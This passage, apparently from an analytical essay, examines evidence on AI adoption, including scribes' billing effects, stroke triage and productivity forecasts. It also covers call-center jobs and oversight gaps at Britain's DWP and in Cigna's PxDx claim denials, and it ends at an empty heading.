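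The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of American health insurers, estimated that AI-assisted coding by hospitals had added $942 million to its members' costs by the end of 2025, according to Emerson (2026), in *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*. This software finds billable diagnoses in hospital records and is a different product from an AI scribe. Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026) attributes about 70 percent of the sum to secondary diagnoses, such as anemia after bowel surgery, which software can sometimes detect from a single laboratory value. The insurers found no matching change in treatment. The American Hospital Association replied that the analysis lacked context. The analysis does have a gap, because an insurance claim records the diagnosis a hospital billed for but usually not how the hospital found it.

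Higher bills may also be more accurate. Suppose a doctor treats a patient's diabetes, high blood pressure and depression in one visit but writes up only the first two. A scribe would include all three, and the visit might qualify for a higher payment. The insurer would pay more for the same care, but the bill would be correct. In Wisconsin, professional coders rated, on a ten-point scale, how well the billing diagnoses matched the notes. Notes written with the scribe averaged 6.87, against 5.94 for the others. The UCSF researchers found no rise in rejected claims, according to Becker's Physician Leadership's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs*, though they could not distinguish extra services from fuller records.

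Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* found that visits at six health systems with scribes shifted to higher-paid codes between 2018 and 2024, and it also favors better documentation as the explanation. Much of that period came before today's scribes, and Medicare's rules for choosing a code changed in 2021, so scribes can't have caused the whole shift. LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026) reports a related defense from companies that sell billing software, which blame the billing system rather than AI.

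There is fairly strong evidence that AI scribes raise billing somewhat, but only weak evidence on how much of the rise is unjustified. The rise itself matters more for the spread of AI, because a hospital that gains a few thousand dollars a year as well as a few minutes per doctor has a much better reason to buy scribes than one that gains only the minutes.

### Why scribes spread when they did

Doctors wanted someone else to write their notes long before AI could do it. The Wisconsin system was paying for remote human scribes for 250 clinicians. After it introduced the AI version, that number fell to 35 and costs fell by $4.4 million, or about $20,000 for each clinician who stopped using a human scribe. Most clinicians in the trial had also used speech-recognition software, which saves typing but still requires the doctor to compose the note. Hospitals already had the demand, the records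 software and, in some cases, a budget, but they lacked a program that could turn a rambling conversation into an organized note until language models made one possible. The timing therefore favors the view that better models drive the spread of AI.

The same view explains much less about where scribes spread next. Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals on Epic's records system used a scribe in 2025, but the rate was 70 percent among nonprofit hospitals and 29 percent among for-profit ones, which could presumably buy the same products. Hospitals with healthier finances were also more likely to have one. Within hospitals, many doctors with a scribe left it off for most visits. The routine-use view predicts these differences between users of the same technology, which look more like the result of money, management and habit than of model quality.

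Clinical notes don't fit every part of the routine-use argument, though, because a missing allergy can be dangerous and hard to notice. Hospitals have accepted AI scribes anyway because a doctor reviews every draft. This review keeps the doctor responsible but limits the time saved, since reading and correcting a draft takes part of the time needed to write one.

A clean test would follow one hospital's use of a scribe before and after the vendor switched to a much better model. Because vendors can change their software without notice, Afshar and Baumann monitored the Wisconsin scribe for sudden shifts in use and documentation. Consultant360 reports that they saw no drift in its performance. But the monitoring was a safety check during a short trial, and it is unclear whether the vendor made a large upgrade in that time.

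### Triage and the order of the queue

Triage means sorting cases by urgency or type to decide which to deal with first. One clinical use is finding strokes in which a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. A specialist can often pull the clot out with a tube threaded up from the groin, but brain tissue dies while the patient waits. The hospital scans the arteries first, and the radiologist who has to read the scan may be busy with others. Triage software checks each scan within minutes and, if it suspects a blockage, alerts the stroke team by phone so that they look at that patient first.

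Juan Carlos Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues tested such a system at four Houston-area stroke centers in a 2023 JAMA Neurology study. The centers switched the software on one after another in random order. Among 243 patients, the time from arrival to the start of clot removal fell by about 11 minutes. Length of stay did not change, and the trial was too small to show reliably whether more patients recovered.

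Reordering a queue shortens the wait for some patients and lengthens it for others. Suppose eight scans are waiting, each takes 6 minutes to read, and the only urgent one is last, so it waits 42 minutes. If software moves it to the front, it is read immediately, and the other seven each wait 6 minutes longer. The total waiting time is the same, but the new order is better if the other patients can safely wait.

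False alarms and missed cases can delay urgent scans. If the software flags two harmless scans along with the urgent one, the urgent one may wait up to 12 minutes behind them. If it misses an urgent scan that was third in line and flags two harmless ones from further back, the urgent scan drops to fifth and waits 24 minutes instead of the 12 it would have waited without the software. Alerts can also add work. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* found single studies in which sepsis alerts and image-reading software increased the staff's workload.

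Stroke triage is a narrow use, made practical by a fast, specialized program that sent alerts to the phones of people who could act on them. It didn't need a general language model.

### Diagnosis in tests and in hospitals

Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) asks questions and orders tests before it names a disease. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported that it solved up to 85 percent of difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. The test used 304 published cases and 21 American and British doctors, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

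The follow-up Microsoft describes is mostly product development. In *Our values in operation*, Microsoft AI says it is creating a health model with Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, and expects the model to improve its Copilot Health product. Hospitals have moved slowly on software that advises on diagnosis or treatment. When the research firm KLAS surveyed health care organizations in 2025, 79 percent used speech technology for clinical notes, while decision support for clinicians was still limited to pilots, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025*. The organizations cited safety and liability as the reasons.

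A test on published cases also leaves out some of the difficulty of practice, because each case has already been written up and has a confirmed answer. A real patient may forget a symptom, refuse a test or have no condition that medicine can name. A hospital would want to know whether its own doctors diagnose better with the system than without it, and how often a confident wrong answer misleads them. Finding out would take a trial with patients, like those already run on scribes.

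Money is the other obstacle. In October 2026, the Peterson institute published a plan to move health care away from administrative tools and toward clinical AI. *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste* (Pennic, 2026) lists the plan's four areas as evidence, coverage, payment and delivery, three of which concern things other than the technology. Scribes and billing tools can bring in revenue under existing payment rules. King and Nori say that MAI-DxO reaches the right diagnosis at lower cost than physicians, but a hospital that earns money from each test may lose income if it orders fewer.

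Volume also favors using AI for notes. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day on 220 days a year writes 4,400 notes, so saving 23 seconds on each saves about 28 hours a year. The same doctor may see only a handful of cases a year as hard as those in the New England Journal. A correct answer in one of those cases could be worth far more than the 28 hours, but the benefit goes mainly to the patient and is much harder to measure in a hospital's accounts.

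Doctors may be using AI for diagnosis without waiting for their hospitals. According to Garewal, the American Medical Association found in early 2026 that 81 percent of physicians used AI professionally, up from 38 percent in 2023. That figure includes note-taking and many other uses, so it doesn't show how many physicians use AI for diagnosis. Hospitals' plans may be shifting too. Heath (2026) reports in *Health AI spend doubles as providers invest in clinical copilots, front-office AI* that health care spending on AI more than doubled in a year, and that providers are now exploring assistants for clinicians as well as tools for dealing with patients.

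## What each view implies for forecasts of economic impact

Forecasting AI's effect on national output requires estimating how many time savings there will be, such as a scribe saving a doctor eight minutes a day, and how large they will be on average. The routine-use and better-models views suggest different estimates, and small differences in these estimates produce very different forecasts.

### The task-share formula

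Many of these forecasts calculate the gain in productivity by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. Economists weight each task by its cost, so work that takes up 2 percent of all spending counts as 2 percent of the economy. Productivity here usually means total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and equipment.

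Suppose Tarrow Pumps, the invented pump maker, spends $40 million a year. Handling its invoices by hand would account for 0.45 percent of that, and AI cuts that cost by 60 percent, so the formula gives a gain of 0.27 percent. After the firm pays for its software licence and contractor, the gain is less than 0.01 percent. The formula must therefore use the saving that remains after the cost of co-invention.

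The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu published the best-known cautious forecast, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, in 2024. He started from an estimate that AI could help with 19.9 percent of American tasks, and assumed that using it would be profitable within ten years for only 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Early experiments on writing and customer support suggested that AI cut the labor cost of a task by 27 percent. Labor made up a little over half the total cost, so the overall saving was about 14.4 percent. Saving 14.4 percent on 4.6 percent of tasks gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over the decade.

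That forecast is now mainly of historical interest, because its inputs describe models from 2023 or earlier. The 23 percent figure came from a study of image recognition, not language models. The estimated savings could also be too high. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, points out that the available evidence comes mostly from tasks that are fairly easy for AI.

Using a similar method, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated gains of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, or between 0.7 and 13 percent over ten years (cited in Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*).

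*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, in which each year of progress in frontier models cut the time a task took by 8 percent. The paper projects a productivity gain of 175.1 percent on the affected tasks. Multiplying that gain by the same 19.9 percent of tasks and a labor share of 57 percent gives about 20 percent over ten years, thirty times Acemoglu's figure. Of that difference, a factor of about four comes from leaving out the test of whether automation is profitable, and a factor of six and a half comes from the larger saving.

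The larger saving is doubtful, because a 175 percent rise in output per hour is not a 175 percent cut in cost. Someone who works 2.75 times as fast needs 64 percent less time. Using 64 percent in the formula lowers the gain to about 7 percent. The gain would be about 12 percent if people bought enough more of the cheaper work to keep total spending on it the same.

The table sets these forecasts beside two made-up cases, one cautious and one ambitious.

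| Forecast | Share of tasks | Saving on their total cost | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Cautious case | 5% | 15% | 0.75% |
| Ambitious case | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, using time saved | 19.9% | 36% | 7% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, as published | 19.9% | 99.8% | 20% |

The last estimate, as published, implies that a fifth of the economy's work becomes almost free. The ambitious case is less extreme but still eight times the cautious one, with four times the share of tasks and twice the saving. Spread evenly over a decade, the cautious case adds about 0.07 percentage points to annual growth and the ambitious one about 0.6.

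On the routine-use view, the share of tasks done with AI grows as organizations digitize records and connect systems, while the saving on each task stays about the same. If the share levelled off at 20 percent once AI was handling most of the paperwork, a 15 percent saving on each task would produce a gain of 3 percent. On the better-models view, each generation of models adds new tasks to the share and saves more on the old ones, so a forecaster should keep raising both numbers.

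### Steps that stay slow

The formula treats each task separately, but most jobs are chains of tasks. Suppose a city office needs ten hours to approve a building permit, four for paperwork and six for a site visit and a decision. Halving the paperwork saves two hours, and halving it again saves only one more. Even if the paperwork took no time, the same staff could approve only two-thirds more permits. A forecaster who kept multiplying larger gains by paperwork's original 40 percent share of the time would overstate the result, because that share shrinks as the paperwork gets faster.

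Economists call the economy-wide version of this problem Baumol's cost disease. As some kinds of work become cheaper, spending shifts to the kinds that do not, and the work that is slow to improve comes to determine how fast the economy grows. *Bridging Distant Ideas* summarizes a 2025 argument by the economist Charles Jones that research faces the same limit, because AI can speed up some steps while others remain hard to improve. Software already fits the pattern, since Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that large gains in writing code led to smaller gains in released programs.

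*Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes a 2026 model of the economy in which growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks, if automation moves on to new tasks fast enough. In the permit office, AI would have to take over the decision soon after the paperwork, and then the visit. The routine-use view gives little reason to expect that, because it predicts that AI will spread to more offices' paperwork while the visit remains the bottleneck everywhere. The better-models view allows for it, at least for steps that need no physical work, such as the decision.

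### The delay while firms reorganize

Reorganizing takes time too, and measured productivity can fall while it lasts. Employees who spend a year redesigning how a firm buys its parts produce nothing the firm can sell that year, and output statistics don't count the new process they are building. Economists call this dip and the later recovery a productivity J-curve.

Suppose a firm's output per worker starts at 100, drops to 95 in the year it reorganizes, returns to 100 in the second year and reaches 104 from the third year on. The firm doesn't recover its lost output until early in the fourth year. Anyone who measured the effect after one year would conclude that AI had cut productivity by 5 percent. *The GenAI Divide* based its 95 percent failure rate on a six-month window, when many firms would still be in this dip.

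Evidence from large companies only partly fits the J-curve. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, collected what 510 American companies wrote about AI in their annual reports from 2016 to 2025. A language model scored each company from 1, for no sign of adoption, to 5, for AI embedded throughout the business. In 2025, 11 percent of companies scored 5 and another 10 percent scored 4. Profit margins followed a J-curve across the scores, with higher margins at the companies that used AI most deeply. Revenue per employee, the measure of productivity, did not differ significantly.

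The profit result may be partly circular. The scoring guide gives a 4 to companies that expect financial results from AI and a 5 to those where AI is central to financial performance, so a company that already makes money from AI will tend to score well. Two-thirds of the high scorers were technology firms, some of which sell AI as well as use it. Yu and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the higher margins.

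The J-curve also makes forecasts hard to test. In its first year, a successful reorganization looks the same as a failed one, so a forecaster can explain away almost any disappointing number by saying the recovery is still to come. That explanation is more convincing if the forecaster said in advance when the recovery would come.

### New products

The formula counts only savings on things organizations already do, so it leaves out the value of a new program that a firm would never have paid programmers to write. Baslandze and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 senior financial executives and found that gains in revenue per worker were most consistently associated with the aims of developing new products and serving customers better, not with cost cutting alone.

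*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels of the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, compares firms' reasons for using AI in 2016–2018 with what later happened in their industries. According to TechInformed, productivity grew relatively faster in industries where firms had often wanted to expand their range of goods or services. Labor's contribution to growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount in industries where firms had wanted to automate labor.

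Firms that are already growing are more likely to launch products, so neither study shows that new products caused the gains. But both fit the finding by Pereira and colleagues that the highest returns came from projects that raised revenue. So the most common uses of AI may be a poor guide to its economic value, and a forecast based only on savings on paperwork will probably be too low.

### Whether faster research matters more

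The formula also leaves out faster research, which could raise productivity in every industry. Several leaders of AI companies expect faster research to be AI's main benefit. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, argues that they are probably wrong.

Output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022. The essay attributes about 0.2 percentage points of that to private research and about the same to public research, together roughly a fifth of the total. It attributes about half to giving workers more equipment. The country spends some twenty times as much on labor in general as on labor in research, so making ordinary work cheaper should be worth more than making research cheaper.

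They also think research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that only 6 of a medical scientist's 14 tasks can be done with abstract reasoning alone, and only 1 of those 6 is among the 5 most important. The other 8 tasks include preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. They argue that by the time AI can do the whole job, it will already be able to do most other jobs. AI research needs less laboratory work, but its experiments need computing power. If computing power is scarce, a larger supply of automated researchers will soon run short of it.

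Critics reply that AI research could still be among the first jobs to be automated. AI researchers earn very high salaries, which makes expensive AI systems worth paying for. A failed experiment usually has minor consequences, and one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, so an unreliable system can still be useful. Few regulations would prevent automation, and the companies that build AI understand this work better than any other. Critics also reject the essay's point that coding tools have not greatly accelerated science, because good coding tools are recent. The essay used GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, to classify research tasks, and OpenAI's business customers only began to use agents heavily in 2026.

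The estimate that research contributes a fifth is good evidence about a period when research labor was always scarce, but much weaker evidence about one when that labor might become cheap. The bottleneck argument holds up better, because if AI does 6 of a scientist's 14 tasks, the other 8 limit how much faster the science can go. For AI research, the key question is how far better ideas can replace experiments, and the essay acknowledges that no good estimate of this exists.

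Broad automation, as Epoch AI uses the term, covers most kinds of work, far more than routine administrative use. The writers expect continued improvements in models to bring it about. Their argument therefore supports the routine-use view that most of the value will be in ordinary jobs across the economy, but also the better-models view of what will produce that value.

### What firms report so far

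In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 69 percent of firms used AI, but 89 percent of executives reported that AI had had no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90 percent reported no effect on employment. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, before the growth in agents later in 2026.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years, and American executives expected 2.25 percent. The overall average is just under half a percentage point a year, about seven times Acemoglu's pace and not far below the ambitious case. The measures differ, though, because sales per employee can also rise when a firm buys more equipment. Executives expected output to rise by 0.8 percent and employment to fall by 0.7 percent, so nearly half of the expected gain would come from fewer workers. American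 employees who answered the same questions expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

Baslandze and colleagues found that executives thought, on average, that AI had raised labor productivity by 1.8 percent in 2025. The changes in revenue and employment that executives attributed to AI implied gains of only about 0.8 percent in finance and other high-skill services, and 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. Revenue may lag behind real improvements, as the J-curve suggests, or executives may overrate a tool they chose to buy. The results for 2026 should help distinguish these explanations, because the executives expected the revenue-based gain to pass 2 percent in finance and high-skill services.

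The amount a firm spends on AI seems to matter more for its employment growth than whether it uses AI. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) matched payments to AI suppliers with employment records at 21,559 American firms. The study counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, and compared it with firms that adopted later. Over the next two years, the third of adopters that spent the most per employee grew their workforce by 10.2 percent more than the comparison firms. The other adopters showed no detectable change.

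This favors the better-models view's emphasis on depth, but the cause is unclear. Heavy spenders may have expected to grow and bought AI for the staff they planned to hire. The gains also appeared mostly in the information sector, which includes software companies. Two of the three researchers work for Ramp, which handles the payments, and its customers are probably keener on technology than most firms. Workforce growth also doesn't show productivity growth, since a firm could hire 10 percent more people and produce only 10 percent more.

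### National productivity

US national productivity figures are too noisy to show which forecast is right. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annualized rate of 3.6 percent for the third quarter alone, and 0.3 percent in manufacturing. Nonfarm growth in the previous three quarters must therefore have averaged about 1.6 percent, annualized.

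Growth of 2.1 percent is 0.2 percentage points above Epoch AI's average for 1988 to 2022. That is more than the cautious case would add in a year and less than the ambitious case would. But the difference between 1.6 and 3.6 percent is far larger than the effect in either case, so we can't attribute one good year to AI. Detecting even the ambitious case would take several years of data.

Epoch AI's research collection *Economic impact of AI* includes an estimate that American output growth has been about 0.3 percentage points higher than reported, because official statistics leave out most of the income that the chipmaker Nvidia generates in the United States. Even if this is right, the extra growth comes from making AI chips, which can raise output before the offices that use AI become any more efficient.

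### Call centers

The effect on jobs may already be visible in customer service. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, reports that the number of call-center workers worldwide was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. In Revelio Labs' 70 quarterly readings since 2009, which are based on online professional profiles, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight.

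Call-center employment began to fall first in rich countries, as AI chatbots spread. In middle-income countries, it moved in step with other office employment until ChatGPT appeared. Since then it has stalled or declined while other white-collar employment has kept growing, so a general slowdown in office hiring is an unlikely explanation. Causes particular to call centers, such as companies moving customers to websites and apps, remain possible.

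If chatbots caused the decline in call-center employment, the timing supports the better-models view, because employment kept growing for years while companies used automated telephone menus and simple scripted chatbots. The decline has been slow, at about 2 percent a year since the peak. One operator's chief executive has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent. If so, either most of the effect has yet to happen, or tasks that AI handles badly, such as dealing with angry customers and unusual complaints, are holding it back.

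The Philippines, a center of the outsourcing business, shows no such fall. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the country's industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still expanding. Global employment can fall while Philippine employment rises if work moves there from richer countries. The Philippine figure also includes information technology and other business services, as well as call centers.

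AI might even speed up the move. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labor more easily when language is less of a barrier. An earlier study found that automatic translation of eBay listings had increased exports by 17.5 percent. By this reasoning, AI that helps an agent in Manila serve customers in more languages could increase demand for such agents, even as chatbots take over simple calls.

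The formula's "saving" can be a loss for the workers who leave. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, only 10.8 percent of those who changed jobs moved into technical support, software or similar roles, where median pay rose by 7 to 13 percent. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Many of those office jobs may be at risk too. Executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues expected routine clerical work's share of employment to fall by more than 2 percentage points within three years.

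### What a forecaster should watch

*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), groups public data into three stages: models become more capable and cheaper, then firms invest and adopt, and then productivity and employment change. Forecasters who think better models drive the spread of AI would look first at model capability and price, while those who think routine use drives it would look first at firms' investment and adoption.

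Prices are the easiest indicator to follow at the first stage. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on tests has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. That figure can mislead forecasters about routine work, because the model accounts for so little of Tarrow's invoice costs that a 13-fold price cut would save about 3 percent. The same cut would reduce the cost of Tarrow's coding agents from $3,000 a month to about $230, and its engineers might then give them far more work. A forecaster who holds the better-models view should therefore also watch how much each firm spends per employee, and whether heavy users pull further ahead after a major release.

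Someone who holds the routine-use view should watch how many firms and departments use AI, how far they connect it to their own systems, and how much they plan to use it. The Census Bureau asks firms whether they expect to use AI in six months, so economists can compare the answers with later use. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, a summary of the paper by Highfill and Samuels, reports that firms' predictions were within 2 percentage points of actual use on average, with large differences between industries. Adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and recently close to their expectations.

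When only about 9 percent of firms used AI, an error of 2 points was over a fifth of the total. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14 percent. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21 percent were. About 18 percent already used it, so a forecast of no change would have been about three points too low, while the firms' forecast was about one point too low. Finance and professional services firms still increased their use faster than they had predicted.

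Yu and colleagues report that in late April 2026, 23 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months. Forecasters can check that figure against the late October survey. If firms' expectations keep proving accurate, they will be an easy way to forecast the share of firms using AI six months ahead. They don't show how deeply firms will use AI, or whether the three-year productivity gains that executives predict will occur. Highfill and Samuels advise forecasters to account for the uncertainty and inconsistency of firms' expectations.

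Counts of firms may not be the best measure of adoption for forecasting economic impact. In *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, Makridis, Highfill and Samuels compared two surveys with output figures by industry. Where more workers said they used AI, output had grown faster since 2020. The Census survey of firms, which they could break down only by industry and not by state, did not show the same pattern, perhaps because managers don't see all of their workers' AI use. But the surveys date from 2025 and early 2026, after much of the growth had happened, so thriving industries may have adopted AI sooner.

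*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every benchmark score for the next five years and still disagree about growth. Evidence on how capable models change workplaces, such as how long firms take to reorganize and which tasks stay slow, is more likely to narrow their disagreement than better data on the models.

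## Where oversight gaps appear

Forecasts of AI's economic effects count what organizations save, but one organization's savings can cause losses for others. Managers tend to check a system most carefully when they would bear the consequences of its mistakes, so oversight may be weaker when the losses fall on someone else.

### When applicants pay for the errors

In the earlier example of AI processing paperwork, an office lost $8.10 per document if each error cost it $500. Suppose the office handles applications for housing support, and an error delays an eligible family's payment, costing the family $500 in late rent charges and borrowing. The office pays $0.60 per document for the AI and a clerk's check instead of $2.50 for handling by hand, so it records a saving of $1.90 per document, and its accounts leave out the family's $500 loss.

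| Per application | Cost to the office | Average cost to applicants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk handles it by hand | $2.50 | $0 | $2.50 |
| AI, then a clerk's check | $0.60 | $10.00 | $10.60 |
| AI with no check, twice as many errors | $0.10 | $20.00 | $20.10 |

With 100,000 applications a year, the office would save $190,000, while 2,000 families would lose a total of $1 million. Dropping the clerk's check would save the office another $50,000 and cost families another $1 million. A more accurate model would help the families but save the office nothing, so the office has no financial reason to pay for one.

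Complaints shift some of the cost back to the office. Even if the office had to fully compensate every family that complained, it would still save money as long as fewer than 19 percent of the affected families complained.

AI adds no losses if clerks working by hand make just as many errors, but an office can tell only if it measured its error rate before it bought the AI. People who hold the routine-use view are probably right that organizations adopt AI where errors do them little harm, but the same errors may do more harm to other people.

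### Why small systems get little scrutiny

A program that sorts letters makes no formal decision about anyone, so there is nothing obvious to review. If a claimant's letter sits in the wrong queue for three weeks, the claimant can't tell whether software, a clerk or the post caused the delay. Each mistake also looks too minor to investigate, and only someone who collects many of them will see a pattern.

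Organizations also get many AI tools without making a purchase that would prompt questions. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a survey that Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned in early 2025, found that about 59 percent of businesses using or planning to use AI meant to invest over the next year in embedding it in tools or systems they already had. A firm that gets a sorting feature this way may never test it.

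Lists of AI systems help only if staff recognize what belongs on them. British public bodies publish records of their systems under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, and Castellacci used these records alongside the American federal inventory. For private firms, he had to rely on examples collected by the World Economic Forum, and those examples can't show what firms leave out.

Organizations also often have no one whose job is to oversee AI. BSI's *Human by Design* (2026) reports that 75 percent of organizations had an AI failure in the past year and 38 percent have an AI governance programme. If both figures describe the same organizations, at least 37 percent had a failure and have no programme. The figures are only a rough guide, because BSI, the British standards body, sells standards and training, and a "failure" could be minor.

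### Letters and medical conditions at a benefits agency

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) administers pensions and benefits for around 23 million people. It uses AI on the letters they send, which it calls whitemail. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes two tools. Whitemail Insights gives each document a label, which staff relay to the team for the relevant benefit. The Vulnerability Scanner produces a daily report of customers who may be vulnerable. Analysts assess the report before passing it to the benefit teams or to specialists who support vulnerable people. DWP also expects the staff who handle a claim to assess documents case by case.

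The analysts can remove people the scanner flagged by mistake, but their report doesn't include the people it missed. Suppose 100 of 10,000 letters come from people in serious trouble, and the scanner flags 200 letters, 80 of them correctly. The analysts would see the 120 false alarms but not the 20 letters it missed. A caseworker will eventually read those 20 letters, but perhaps too late. To find them sooner, DWP would have to sample the letters the scanner didn't flag, and a random sample of 500 would contain about one of the 20.

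*DWP AI*, a blog post on the department's systems, points out that press stories about whitemail and two abandoned DWP trials came about only because of freedom of information requests. According to The Independent, DWP's internal data protection assessment said that people whose letters the tool scans "do not need to know about their involvement in the initiative". Meagan Levin of the charity Turn2us objected that the letters can contain medical records and financial details. DWP kept the tool in use, and its public record says it is still adjusting both tools in response to what staff report. The disclosures revealed the secrecy around the scanner, but not how many vulnerable people it misses.

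Staff found it much easier to see the faults in another DWP tool. People who claim Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for those whose illness or disability limits their work, describe their condition in their own words. Since July 2020, software has matched these descriptions to DWP's standard list. The software had processed 735,000 cases and saved 40,000 hours, about three minutes a case, according to DWP slides published by the public-sector technology site UKAuthority.

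The software was right only 35 percent of the time. It used fuzzy matching, which looks for similar text, and matched complex post-traumatic stress disorder to "coma", a torn rotator cuff to "termination of pregnancy" and the partial amputation of a foot to "partial sight". Staff corrected 65 percent of cases by hand, which the slides describe as time-consuming and frustrating.

Here the human check worked, because staff could see the claimant's words beside the wrong answer. Anyone who judged the tool only by hours saved would still have called it a success. The slides propose a large language model as the fix and show it matching the shoulder injury to "rotator cuff injury". Better models can evidently make routine work more accurate, even where an office already saves time with a poor one.

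### Choosing whom to investigate

DWP also uses machine learning to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first payment of Britain's main working-age benefit. The model flags risky requests, and staff investigate them and make the decision. In December 2024 The Guardian reported that an internal DWP analysis had found statistically significant differences in how the model treated people by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP replied that a person always made the final decision.

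That safeguard protects people from a wrong refusal better than from a wrong investigation. An official can clear an innocent applicant, but the applicant will still have waited for an advance that was meant to arrive quickly. If the model flags one group too often, members of that group will wait more often, even if officials decide every case correctly.

DWP has strong reasons to look for fraud. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) puts overpayments at £9.5 billion in 2024–25, or 3.3 percent of benefit spending, and estimates that DWP's counter-fraud work saved £4.5 billion over three years, though most of that work may not have involved AI. Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud* reports that the auditors raised concerns about fairness.

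Publicity has had a clearer effect on what DWP discloses than on how the model works. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the department released heavily redacted operational details after years of campaigning. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, told a parliamentary committee that DWP had "rarely been proactive" in publishing information about these systems.

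The checks that DWP describes deal largely with security. UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) records an MP asking whether DWP had discussed its AI purchases with the government's digital and cybersecurity bodies. DWP answered that suppliers must provide AI and security evidence, which it assesses against security requirements throughout the contract. It did not mention any discussions. These checks are useful, but a letter scanner could pass all of them and still fail to identify vulnerable people.

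In October 2026 the National Audit Office concluded that DWP takes a "differentiated approach to risk" and tests new ideas before expanding them, but should apply good practice more consistently. Grading AI systems by risk is sensible, but the grade for letter sorting depends on whether DWP counts the harm a missed letter does to the person who wrote it.

### An insurer's batch denials

The best-documented insurance case is PxDx, a system used by Cigna, a large American health insurer. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) described it for ProPublica in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Cigna kept a list of the tests and procedures it would cover for each diagnosis. When a claim didn't match the list, the software marked it for denial and sent it in a batch to a company doctor. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 denials took about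 ten seconds.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of medical review in total, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes per claim. Cigna used doctors because insurance rules in many states require one to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, but they made these denials with almost no review.

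The fault surfaced because journalists obtained internal documents and former employees talked. Few patients would have uncovered it, since each saw only a letter about one bill. One patient who appealed, a doctor in Maryland, had been billed about $350 for a blood test, and an outside reviewer had to overturn the denial. Cigna expected only about 5 percent of people to appeal. In the housing example, the office still saved money until the share of families who complained reached 19 percent.

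Cigna said that PxDx was a simple tool for matching codes, that it didn't use AI, and that it did not deny anyone care because patients had already been treated. But PxDx did deny payment for that treatment. Cigna may be right that PxDx isn't AI, since matching codes against a list needs no machine learning. If so, an inventory of AI systems would have left out a tool that shaped hundreds of thousands of decisions, whereas an inventory of automated decisions would have included it.

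Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and in 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed. California has passed a law under which only a qualified clinician can deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna already had doctors signing its denials, so such a rule will change little unless somebody also checks how long the clinicians spend on each case and what they read.

### How reviewers treat automated advice

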